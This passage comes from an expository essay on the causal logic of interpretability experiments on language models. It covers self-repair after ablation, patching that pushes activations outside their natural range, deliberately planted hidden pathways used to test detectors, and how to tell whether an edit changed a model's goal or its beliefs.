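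### A response that was there before the ablation

The backup in the toy model responds in proportion to the change in P. McGrath and colleagues used a different toy model, in which the backup adds nothing while the primary has its normal value and otherwise adds the primary's full normal contribution. Both backups follow fixed equations, so neither violates modularity, but they respond differently to partial interventions. If an experimenter halves P, the proportional backup supplies 0.5 and Y stays at 1, while the switch-like backup supplies 1 and Y rises to 1.5. Complete ablation can't distinguish them because both then supply 1.

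Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They used four models that judge statements true or false, and in each they located one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons by degrees from their normal values (a dose λ of +1) to the values they take on the opposite statement (−1). Within this range, the contribution E of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

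E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is a baseline that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the component's fixed response to the primary neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, meaning they worked against the primary signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of a component's range. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, all with negative slopes.

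If this is right, ablation reveals a response that the component has in every run, rather than activating a backup. The law could also explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, because setting an activation to zero amounts to a different dose on each prompt. Layer normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, so its share seems to depend on the task and the components. The evidence is limited, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the response levels off at doses beyond −1.

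How a repair should be described depends on the baseline, which is the later component's output before any ablation. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a score and a later one that subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. It would fall by the same amount if the later component were a backup with the equation B := 0.7(x − P), where P is the first component's output. Both later components have a slope of −0.7 with respect to P and a measured repair of 0.7x, but before the ablation one lowers the score and the other adds nothing. The size of the repair therefore can't show whether the later component started adding to the score or stopped subtracting from it.

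### Finding a dormant backup

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups only because they had ablated the right three heads together. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, makes the search systematic. The researcher supplies a set S of primary components, here the three name movers. For every other head u, the method compares the effect of ablating u in the intact model with the effect of ablating it when S is already gone. Writing z for the list of the model's scores for every possible next token:

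effect with S present = z(intact) − z(without u)
effect with S removed = z(without S) − z(without S and u)
score of u = size of effect with S removed − size of effect with S present

The "size" is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the intact model assigns to each token. Raising every token's score equally therefore counts as no change, and tokens the model would almost never choose count for little. The subtraction removes heads that were already important in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in u's effect equals the sum of all u's interactions with the members of S, including those involving several members at once, so testing every subset is unnecessary.

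They also prove that some backups are undetectable by the usual measures. Let q be 1 when the primary path is working and 0 when it isn't. Two components, b and n, both have an activation of 1, and ablation sets either to 0. The output is:

Y := q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, Y is 1 whatever b is, so ablating or nudging b doesn't change Y. The same is true of n, which isn't in the equation. Any score based only on a component's activation, the output's gradient with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the component alone must therefore be the same for b and n. But when q is 0, Y equals b, so ablating b destroys the output, while ablating n still does nothing.

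Gong and colleagues tested how well their score ranks the eight documented backups among the 141 heads that aren't name movers. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which would be 0.5 with guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best of the standard scores they computed on the intact model, a refined form of attribution patching, reached 0.665. Looking only at effects after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from comparing effects with and without the name movers. The refined attribution method reached 0.938 when they used it to make the same comparison.

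The proof covers only scores that consider one component at a time in the intact model, and real backups can be detected in other ways. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracks that of the name movers reached 0.93 without any ablation. Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name reached 0.96, but this requires knowing what to look for.

As a control for the main result, Gong and colleagues tested whether any equally severe disruption would bring the same heads to the top. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, overall change to the output and depth. Removing those sets gave an average of only 0.40. Layer normalisation doesn't explain the result either, since holding its scaling fixed raised recovery to 0.983.

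The list of backups could also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues had compiled it by ablating the same three heads. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list of five dormant heads, using only the intact model's attention and weights and the heads' direct contributions. Their method scored 0.983 on that list, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time.

One experiment tested whether these heads carry the repair by ablating the name movers while holding other heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond. Holding the eight documented backups fixed lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Holding the method's top eight lowered it by 0.90, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. Only four of the method's top eight were documented backups, but the documented list may be incomplete.

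The evidence from other models is weaker. No one has a list of known backups for them, so Gong and colleagues used a task in which a model continues a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed the four heads most responsible for this, along with ten more that their method picked out. In all eight models, from six families, this did more damage than removing ten random heads instead of the chosen ten, by a factor of 6.7 on average across families. But the refined attribution method, which examined only the intact models, averaged 6.9. In a further test on four groups of heads, the rank correlation between the score and directly measured repair averaged only 0.12. The method clearly finds heads that matter outside the original circuit, but so far its advantage over simpler methods has been established only on that circuit.

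### What a null result shows

If ablating a component doesn't change the output, the component's total effect is negligible for that replacement value on those inputs. For some purposes that is enough. An engineer may only need to know whether deleting the name movers would stop GPT-2 small from naming Mary, and the ablation shows that it would not.

If ablating a component leaves the output unchanged, that doesn't show that the component contributes nothing when the model runs normally. In the ticket-buying model, an engineer might ablate the activations that she thinks represent the goal of saving money and find that the bookings stay the same. The activations may be irrelevant, or later attention heads may have recovered the information she removed from the word "cheapest" in the user's instructions.

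Patching in the opposite direction sometimes reveals a hidden contribution. Suppose the toy backup can't go below zero, so B := max(0, x − P). Removing P from a run with x = 1 still leaves Y unchanged. But in a run with x = 0, setting P to 1 leaves B at 0 and raises Y from 0 to 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of removal equals the effect of restoration plus an interaction term, which is −1 in the toy example. They found that this term is negative for one of GPT-2 small's name movers. On the same task in the larger GPT-2 medium, the two kinds of patching ranked heads very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.15.

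Restoration also misses some causes. If the toy backup B can go below zero, as in the original equations, setting P to 1 when x is 0 changes B to −1 and leaves Y at 0. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoration shows almost no effect for the heads that detect the repeated name, because those heads matter only when others are active too.

A more general approach is to look at what the ablation changes first. Mazaheri and colleagues call B a "most immediate child" of P because the direct arrow is the only path from P to B. No other path can cancel the effect, so the ablation changes B from 0 to 1 even though Y stays the same. They prove that a researcher who can intervene on enough variables at once can recover the whole causal diagram despite cancellations, provided that these immediate effects are detectable and there are no hidden common causes. The number of variables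 needed depends on how many separate paths connect two parts of the system, and a language model has a great many such paths.

A null result from ablating two components together is stronger evidence than a null result from ablating one, but a third component might still be compensating. Wang and colleagues checked their 26-head circuit, which includes backup heads, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. When the heads were chosen at random, the two margins stayed close. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the margins up to 3.09 apart, compared with the full model's normal margin of 3.56. Ablating more heads also doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while replacing only the circuit's 26 lowered it by about 4.7.

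### Causal relevance, causal role and recovery in animals

A change in the output is also hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is the operation it performs. An ablation can establish relevance, but several accounts of the role may fit the same result. To decide between them, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and deriving from it where and when an effect should appear, and which later quantities should and should not change.

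Wang and colleagues had evidence of this kind for the name movers. They used the heads' weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This supports the claim that the heads copy names, and it doesn't depend on how the rest of the network responds to their removal.

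Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one of the brain regions involved in song disrupts a bird's singing at once, but after a permanent lesion to the region, the song deteriorates and then recovers. They explain that sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does. Sudden silencing therefore makes the region look more important to song than it proves to be in the long run. The risk in GPT-2 small is the opposite, because ablation makes the name movers look less important than they are in the intact model.

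The finch's recovery may be a different kind of case. The bird's nervous system can change during recovery, so the bird may be more like a network that engineers ablate and then train further. Alternatively, its brain may already have had a slow regulatory process that gradually cancels the lesion's effect, and a model that included this process would have the same equations before and after the lesion. The lesion results alone are not enough to tell which description is right.

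Another of Hu and colleagues' examples is closer to the backup heads. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The quick recovery leaves little time for rewiring, and silencing both sides revealed a dependence that silencing one did not, as in GPT-2 small. But the intact side of the mouse's brain restored activity in the silenced side, whereas the backup heads take over the name movers' function while the name movers stay ablated.

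## Invariance, and interventions that push a network into unnatural states

An engineer who ablates a component or adds a vector also chooses the strength of the intervention, and a strong intervention can put a network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Whether the result is evidence about ordinary inputs depends on invariance, the third assumption behind a causal claim about a goal. A relation is invariant if it still holds under some range of interventions and background conditions.

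### A spring and its limits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring that obeys Hooke's law:

F = −kX

Here X is how far someone stretches the spring, F is the force with which it pulls back and k is its stiffness. Suppose k is 2 newtons per centimetre. Stretching the spring by 5 centimetres gives a pull of 10 newtons, and stretching it by 10 gives 20. At 30 centimetres the law predicts 60 newtons, but the spring has snapped and doesn't pull at all. The law is still a correct causal claim about this spring, as long as it is stated with the range of stretches over which it holds.

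Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, distinguishes changes in background conditions, such as a spring's colour, from interventions on the variables in the relation itself, such as stretching the spring. Nearly every true generalisation is stable under some background changes. For example, all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes, and they still would have been if China had had a different leader. But putting a penny in his pocket would not have turned it into a dime. Woodward therefore counts a relation as invariant only if it holds under at least some interventions on its own variables.

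Above that threshold, invariance comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. A driver can use this relation to reach a chosen speed, but it fails on a hill, in a headwind, after someone cleans the spark plugs, or if the driver stamps hard enough to break the pedal. The engineering principles behind the car hold in all these conditions, so they are more invariant than the pedal relation. This comparison is easy because the range of conditions in which the principles hold contains the range for the pedal relation. For many pairs of relations, neither range contains the other, so there is no single scale of invariance, and calling a relation invariant is not very informative without stating its range.

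The equations in a neural network's code resemble the laws of physics, which still hold even when a spring snaps. Researchers usually look for coarser relations, such as "the stronger this feature, the more likely the model is to book the cheapest train". These resemble Hooke's law or the pedal relation, and they can fail even when the code runs as usual.

### Steering at different strengths and on different prompts

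Steering shows how narrow the range can be. In the invented network from the beginning, H1 := max(0, 2X), H2 := max(0, H1 − 1) and Y := 3 × H2. The table shows how much the output changes when we subtract various amounts from H1.

| Input | Normal output | Subtract 1 | Subtract 2 | Subtract 4 | Subtract 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | −3 | −6 | −12 | −15 |
| 2 | 9 | −3 | −6 | −9 | −9 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
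| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule "each unit subtracted lowers the output by 3" holds up to a strength of 5 when the input is 3, up to 3 when the input is 2, and up to 1 when the input is 1. It never holds when the input is 0. At strength 4, the average change over the four inputs is −6, but none of the inputs has a change of −6.

Large models also vary in both ways. Duan found variation across contexts, and Ahmad and colleagues found it at doses beyond a neuron's usual values. Many experiments use much larger doses. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites work that multiplies feature values by up to 15. Measuring an effect at that strength on one set of prompts gives a single point on a dose-response curve, which may not be linear and may differ for other prompts.

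### How patching leaves the natural range

Patching seems safer than steering because it uses only numbers that the network produced itself. But two natural numbers can make an unnatural pair. Grant and colleagues prove this for a class of inputs whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Take two points on the edge of the disc, written as distances from its centre:

source: (r, 0)
target: (0, r)

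Patching the first coordinate from the source into the target gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r. The patched point is outside the disc, although the network does produce each coordinate's value.

Their general result is that every possible patch stays inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes qualifies. For any other convex shape, some patches between natural points land outside, but not all do. In the disc of radius r, for example, any patch between two points within r/√2 of the centre stays inside.

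Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a change of coordinates so that patching some of the new coordinates gives the output that a proposed algorithm predicts. They measured divergence as the least total distance that the edited activations would have to move to match natural ones. All three methods produced more divergence than there was between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because divergence can be harmless.

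Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so everything after that layer is unchanged, however large v is. Similarly, in the invented network, subtracting 6 from H1 when the input is 2 gives H1 = −2, a value that no input could produce, but the next layer gives the same output as it does for H1 = 0.

Divergence is pernicious, in Grant and colleagues' term, when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. They give an example with four activations a, b, c and d, and three units in the next layer:

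unit 1 := max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
unit 2 := max(0, b − 0.5)
unit 3 := max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B activations makes the network answer "A", as expected.

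| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

On the first B input, the answer changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. On the second, the same vector changes the answer through unit 1, which the network uses for class A. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both interventions as equally successful.

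Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states and checking whether the effect survives. For the first B input it doesn't, which they take to confirm that the effect came from the divergence. However, an average of natural states can itself be unnatural. The nearest mixture here is the midpoint between the two class A states, where the total is also zero, so the check would also reject the second edit, which did not involve unit 3.

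A hidden pathway can also have no effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", whose score rises with a number supplied by the context. On natural inputs, the network answers "C" only if that number is above 1.25. After the edit to the first B input, a number above 0.75 is enough, because unit 3 adds to the score for "C". A researcher who tested the edit only with numbers below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Testing every context is not feasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges and trying it in varied contexts.

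They also trained DAS to bring each patched state close to the average of natural states with the same variable values, instead of training it on the output. In a small synthetic network this reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and patching still gave the predicted answer more than 99% of the time. The resulting coordinates also worked better on a part of the task left out of training. But they stress that a hidden pathway can still be active even when the divergence is smaller.

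### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through a hidden pathway, so there is no way to check a method for detecting them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. The models continued phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are" in one task, and phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she" in the other.

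Each planted unit measures the activations at some layer along a direction u and turns on only above a threshold b:

a := max(0, u · x − b)

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any of their prompts. The planted unit is therefore inactive on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes u · x above b turns the unit on, and its output can then change the answer. Liu and Chen could switch the planted units off and repeat any intervention. If an intervention no longer produced the intended answer, its earlier success had depended on the planted units.

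Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions. The first added new units. The second fed the signal into one existing neuron, and the third spread it over 64. The fourth spread it over 128 and kept each neuron's value within its range on ordinary prompts, so that only the combination of values was unnatural. In all, they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

They first tested whether distance from the natural activations identifies wrong-route successes. They scored each detector by the chance that a random wrong-route success ranks above a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across the four models and two tasks. The two clamping tests are Liu and Chen's own.

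| Planted pathway | Distance to the nearest natural state | Clamping to natural ranges | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons kept in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often did worse than guessing, which means that wrong-route successes tended to be closer to the natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the normal route often needs a larger change. A distance measure that accounts for how widely natural activations spread in each direction scored 0.60 to 0.82 in GPT-2 small but only 0.28 to 0.50 in Qwen. Distance was sometimes useful for a different task. When Liu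 and Chen included failed interventions and looked for any in which the planted units supplied most of the margin between the two answers, a distance measure that Grant and colleagues had used scored 0.53 to 0.84.

Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens after the edit. They record the range of each later neuron in natural runs that end in the same answer. Then they repeat the intervention, force every neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest end of it, and measure how much of the margin disappears:

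hidden-pathway contribution = (margin after the intervention − margin with clamping) ÷ typical natural margin

Negative results count as zero. Suppose the typical margin is 4, and an intervention produces a margin of 5, which clamping reduces to 1. The contribution is then (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1, so activity outside the normal ranges accounted for an amount equal to the typical margin.

This works well for the first three kinds of pathway, but they are easy cases. Clamping a new unit that is always silent on natural inputs effectively switches it off, which is nearly Liu and Chen's definition of a wrong-route success. The fourth kind is a better test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on it in the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards a local patch of natural states before clamping them raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, except on the pronoun task in Qwen, where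 no method was reliably better than guessing.

Some intervention methods find hidden pathways far more often than others. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with one of the first three kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mostly on the planted units. DAS keeps whatever produces the right answer, and the planted pathway was often the easiest. On the agreement task, where the models' own signal is strong, this share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in Qwen.

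The strength of an intervention mattered even when its direction was sound. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the unmodified models, then applied the directions it found at 0.2 to 4 times the usual strength with the pathways in place. On the pronoun task, 31% to 77% of the successes then depended mostly on the planted units. They also tried penalizing unnatural activity in later layers, but only in GPT-2 small. The penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied on planted units from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

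### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planting pathways in a model tests what a detector can find but doesn't measure how often such pathways occur, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to unmodified models. They counted the successful interventions with a hidden-pathway contribution above 1. For patching, adding average differences and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

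They then tried to produce edits that exceeded the threshold by preventing DAS from using the direction it would normally find, along with the directions in which the activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B with one such component excluded, the search still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of the successes exceeded the threshold. The model's own signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions. The exception was Qwen, where 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task exceeded the threshold with one component excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. All of these cases involved edits at the last token. The neurons responsible were ones the model normally uses, but the edits drove them outside their usual ranges.

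These are only candidates for wrong-route successes, because the unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later components, which makes the lost margin hard to interpret.

The low rates elsewhere are reassuring about only one kind of pathway. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes of the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed in range. The test also checks only neurons at the final token position, so it could miss a route through attention heads. Results from a single configuration are also unreliable. Repeating one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor changed the number of wrong-route successes from 246 to 66.

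### Certificates for a stated range

Any percentage of successful interventions depends on which interventions the researchers tried. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to state that choice and attach a statistical guarantee to the result. The researcher specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The quantity to certify is the average score over both distributions:

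θ = E[score(input, intervention)]

If she fixes the number of tests in advance, a standard bound requires 738 tests to estimate θ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The bound is not valid if she keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, as many people do. Asiaee's certificates use intervals that remain valid however often she checks. She can also test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, if she gives them less weight in the average to compensate.

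One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the range of interventions matters. The network recognised handwritten digits, and a compressed version that kept half of the 512 units in one layer was meant to respond to interventions in the same way. Each test swapped a random selection of the remaining units' activations with their values on another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 98.4% of the time, and 93 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 55.9% of the time.

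A certificate is weaker than a statement of invariance in that it covers only an average. Hooke's law holds for every stretch within its range, whereas an explanation with an average score of 98.4% may always fail on some interventions within its range. A certificate also has the same limits as the score it is based on. In Liu and Chen's models, a researcher could certify that DAS produces the right answer more than 80% of the time, even though most of the successes depend on planted units. Asiaee accepts that the method can reliably estimate a stated quantity but can't establish that the quantity captures the network's mechanism.

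### Do unnatural states void causal claims?

Critics of interventions on networks could build a general argument from these findings:

1. A causal claim about a network has to rest on what happens when someone intervenes on it.
2. Many interventions put the network in a state that no natural input would produce.
3. What a network does in such a state is not evidence about what causes its behaviour.
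4. So those interventions don't support causal claims.

An interventionist accepts the first premise, and Grant and colleagues' measurements support the second, but the third is weak. Woodward holds that an intervention need not be physically possible if a well-grounded theory lets us work out what would follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the example of the moon and the tides. We can always find out what would follow from changing a network's activations, and more easily than for the moon, because an engineer can write the numbers into memory and run the program instead of relying on a theory.

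The third premise would also rule out good experiments. An intervention is supposed to separate a variable from the things that usually accompany it. Forcing a barometer's needle down on a fine day shows that the needle doesn't cause storms because it creates a combination of pressure and reading that a working barometer would hardly ever produce. If cheap trains are nearly always slow, any experiment that separates the effects of "cheap" and "slow" has to create an unusual state.

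The argument is more convincing against a narrower target, the inference from "this state would produce that output" to "this is how the network normally produces that output". An intervention can establish the first claim without establishing the second. For example, stretching a spring to 30 centimetres shows that such a stretch breaks it, which is a true causal claim but doesn't explain how the spring holds a door shut.

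One run establishes the first claim for a given input, because the program gives the same result each time, apart from any random choices it makes. Running the edit on a sample of inputs and strengths extends the claim to the population they came from, and a certificate gives the confidence level. The claim can be true whether or not the state is natural. In Grant and colleagues' example, adding the vector to the first B input causes the answer "A", even though a normally silent unit is responsible. This may be all an engineer needs if she only wants to control the output. Liu and Chen also accept that unnatural activity may not be a problem if the claim is only that a set of directions is sufficient to control behaviour.

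Woodward's minimal condition for causation requires only that some intervention on X changes Y, so it does not separate the claim that a direction can change a model's answer from the claim that it does so in normal operation. By that standard, a direction that works only through a planted unit is a cause of the model's answer, even though it never affects the answer through that unit on ordinary prompts. For a claim about the normal mechanism, the relation therefore has to hold within the range of values and combinations of values that occur on natural inputs.

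Researchers can test that claim in several ways. They can intervene at moderate strength, using values from natural runs, to test the relation where it is supposed to hold. They can also clamp later neurons to their natural ranges to test whether the effect depends on activity that ordinary runs lack. Clamping gives better evidence than measuring how far the edited state is from natural ones, because the rest of the network's response is what matters. A third test is to remove the proposed route and run the network on ordinary inputs. Deleting unit 3 in Grant and colleagues' example leaves every natural answer unchanged, so unit 3 is not part of how the network normally recognises class A. In a large model, though, self-repair can hide the effect of such a deletion. None of these tests reliably rules out a pathway that consists of an unusual combination of ordinary values.

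If an edit makes the ticket-buying model book the fastest train for a user who asked for the cheapest, the engineer can check whether later activity looks as it does in runs where users ask for the fastest train. She can also check whether the model still books the fastest train when she clamps that activity to the ranges seen in those runs. If the model has only ever bought the cheapest train, she has no such runs to compare. She could still show that the edit makes the model book the fastest train, but not that it does so through the mechanism the model would use if it were choosing trains to save time.

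## What would count as intervening on a goal

An edit can pass every check so far without being an edit to a goal. It might change one feature and disturb no others, keep every activation in its natural range and work only through parts of the network that ordinary runs use. But those parts might be the ones that register fares. The usual argument for a goal edit goes like this:

1. An engineer edited a pattern of activations that she takes to represent the goal.
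2. The behaviour changed in the way that a change of goal would predict.
3. So the edit changed the goal.

The second step supports the conclusion only if other explanations predict a different result, and three of them often predict the same one. The edit may have changed the model's beliefs about its situation. It may have changed the decision rule, which turns a goal and a belief into an action. Or it may have changed the output directly, so that the action no longer depends on the goal or the belief.

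### An agent that moves to red

A very small agent is enough to show how these explanations come apart. A red object and a blue object each lie to the left (−1) or right (+1) of the agent, at positions R and B. The agent registers the positions as r and b, has a goal G, and makes a move A:

r := R
b := B
G := red
A := r if G is red, b if G is blue

The first of three edits fixes r at +1, so the agent always takes red to be on the right. The second switches G to blue. The third copies b into r, so the slot for red's position holds blue's position. The table shows the agent's move in every possible layout.

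| Red | Blue | No edit | Fix r at +1 | Set G to blue | Copy b into r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A researcher who wants to show that an edit made the agent pursue blue would naturally put red on the left and blue on the right. In that layout, the unedited agent goes left to red, and all three edits send it right to blue. Going to blue is therefore no evidence that an edit gave the agent a new goal rather than a fixed belief about red.

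Testing the agent in more layouts helps with that comparison. When blue is on the left, an agent with r fixed at +1 still goes right, while an agent with the goal of reaching blue goes left. Across all four layouts, fixing r takes the agent to blue only half the time, no more often than with no edit.

But we can't distinguish switching the goal from copying b into r, however many layouts we test. If the goal is switched to blue, A = b = B. If b is copied into r and the goal stays red, A = r = b = B. The two edited agents make the same move in every situation, although the first wants blue and the second wants red but is wrong about where red is.

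### A second use for the belief, and for the goal

To tell these two agents apart, we need another process that uses r. Suppose the agent also answers the question "where is red?" by reporting r. The next table adds a direct push to the right and a reversed decision rule, under which the agent moves away from its target.

| Edit | Move | Report of red's position |
|---|---|---|
| None | R | R |
| Fix r at +1 | +1 | +1 |
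| Set G to blue | B | R |
| Copy b into r | B | B |
| Reverse the rule | −R | R |
| Push the output, A := +1 | +1 | R |

No two rows are the same. The agent whose goal has changed and the agent with b copied into r both go to blue, but the first still reports correctly where red is, while the second reports that red is where blue is. The agent's report also distinguishes a fixed belief from a push on the output, which produce the same moves. Identifying the reversed rule requires layouts with both objects on the same side, because when they are always on opposite sides, −R equals B and moving away from red looks the same as moving towards blue.

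The ticket-buying model has many such second uses of the fares. It may quote the fare in a confirmation message, add up the cost of a return journey or refuse a ticket that exceeds the user's budget. These should all stay correct if an edit made the model book the fastest train by changing its goal, but some should go wrong if the edit worked by garbling the fares.

A correct report is not conclusive, though, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place. In the toy agent, the move might depend on one copy of r and the report on another. Copying b into only the first would then give the same result as the table shows for a changed goal. A second choice that depends on G, such as which object to keep when offered one, would distinguish the two cases. An agent with a new goal would take blue, while one with a corrupted copy of r would take red.

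An opponent could always suppose that the edit corrupted that choice too. But that explanation needs another coincidence for every added test, while a changed goal would predict all the results from one change. So the evidence for a goal edit gets stronger as we test more, and more varied, things that depend on the goal, while a thousand more bookings of the same kind add little.

### Where the decision rule and the goal trade off

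Reversing an agent's goal can produce the same behavior as reversing its decision rule. Suppose U(a) measures how well action a serves the goal, and the agent picks the action with the highest U. If an edit makes it pick the action with the lowest U instead, the edit may have changed the goal from U to −U, or it may have changed the rule from maximizing to minimizing. We can't tell which from the agent's choices on that task, however many we record.

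Other uses of the rule again help to locate the change. If the same rule serves several goals, reversing it should make the model fail at all of them. A model that now books the most expensive train, the worst hotel and the longest taxi route probably has a damaged rule. If only its choice of trains has reversed, the change is more likely to be in its goal for trains.

When beliefs and goals come in degrees, a change in one can have the same effect on behaviour as a change in the other. Suppose changing trains saves £15 over a direct service, and the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to missing the connection and treats missing it as a loss of £100. The expected loss is £10, so the model books the connection. After an edit, it books the direct train. The edit may have raised the probability to 0.2, or it may have raised the loss to £200. Either way, the expected loss is now £20, which is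 more than the saving. Because the probability and the loss affect the choice only through their product, the two edits lead to the same choice at every fare.

To tell whether an edit changed the model's estimate of the risk or the weight it gives to the delay, we can test the model on a decision that depends on the probability of missing the connection but not on how bad the delay would be. Insurance that costs £8 and pays £50 if the traveller misses the connection is worth £5 at a probability of 0.1 and £10 at a probability of 0.2. For a traveller already booked on the connection, the model should buy the insurance if the edit raised its estimate from 0.1 to 0.2, but not if the edit changed only the weight it gives to the delay.

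### Starting a behaviour and stopping one

Stopping an agent from doing something is usually easier than making it do something new. *How to Change a Mind*, a study of how people plan interventions on each other's mental states, starts from this asymmetry. Causing someone to act requires both the relevant belief and the relevant desire, but removing either prevents the action. In the study's experiments, adults and children aged eight to ten chose interventions that fitted this pattern, while children aged five to seven did not. The experiments concern people's intuitive theory of minds, so they don't show that minds or networks work this way. But any system that needs both a goal and a belief to act will have the same asymmetry.

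An ablation that stops the ticket-buying model from choosing the cheapest train is weak evidence about its goal, because it could have removed either the goal or the model's information about fares. An edit that produces a new, well-directed behaviour is more informative, because changing the goal alone can do this only if the model already has the information the behaviour needs. If such a change made the model book the fastest train, the model must have registered journey times before the edit, which an engineer can check. If journey times became available to later layers only after the edit, the edit did more than change the goal.

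### Changing what actions lead to

All these tests assume that the system has a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test of whether it does. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

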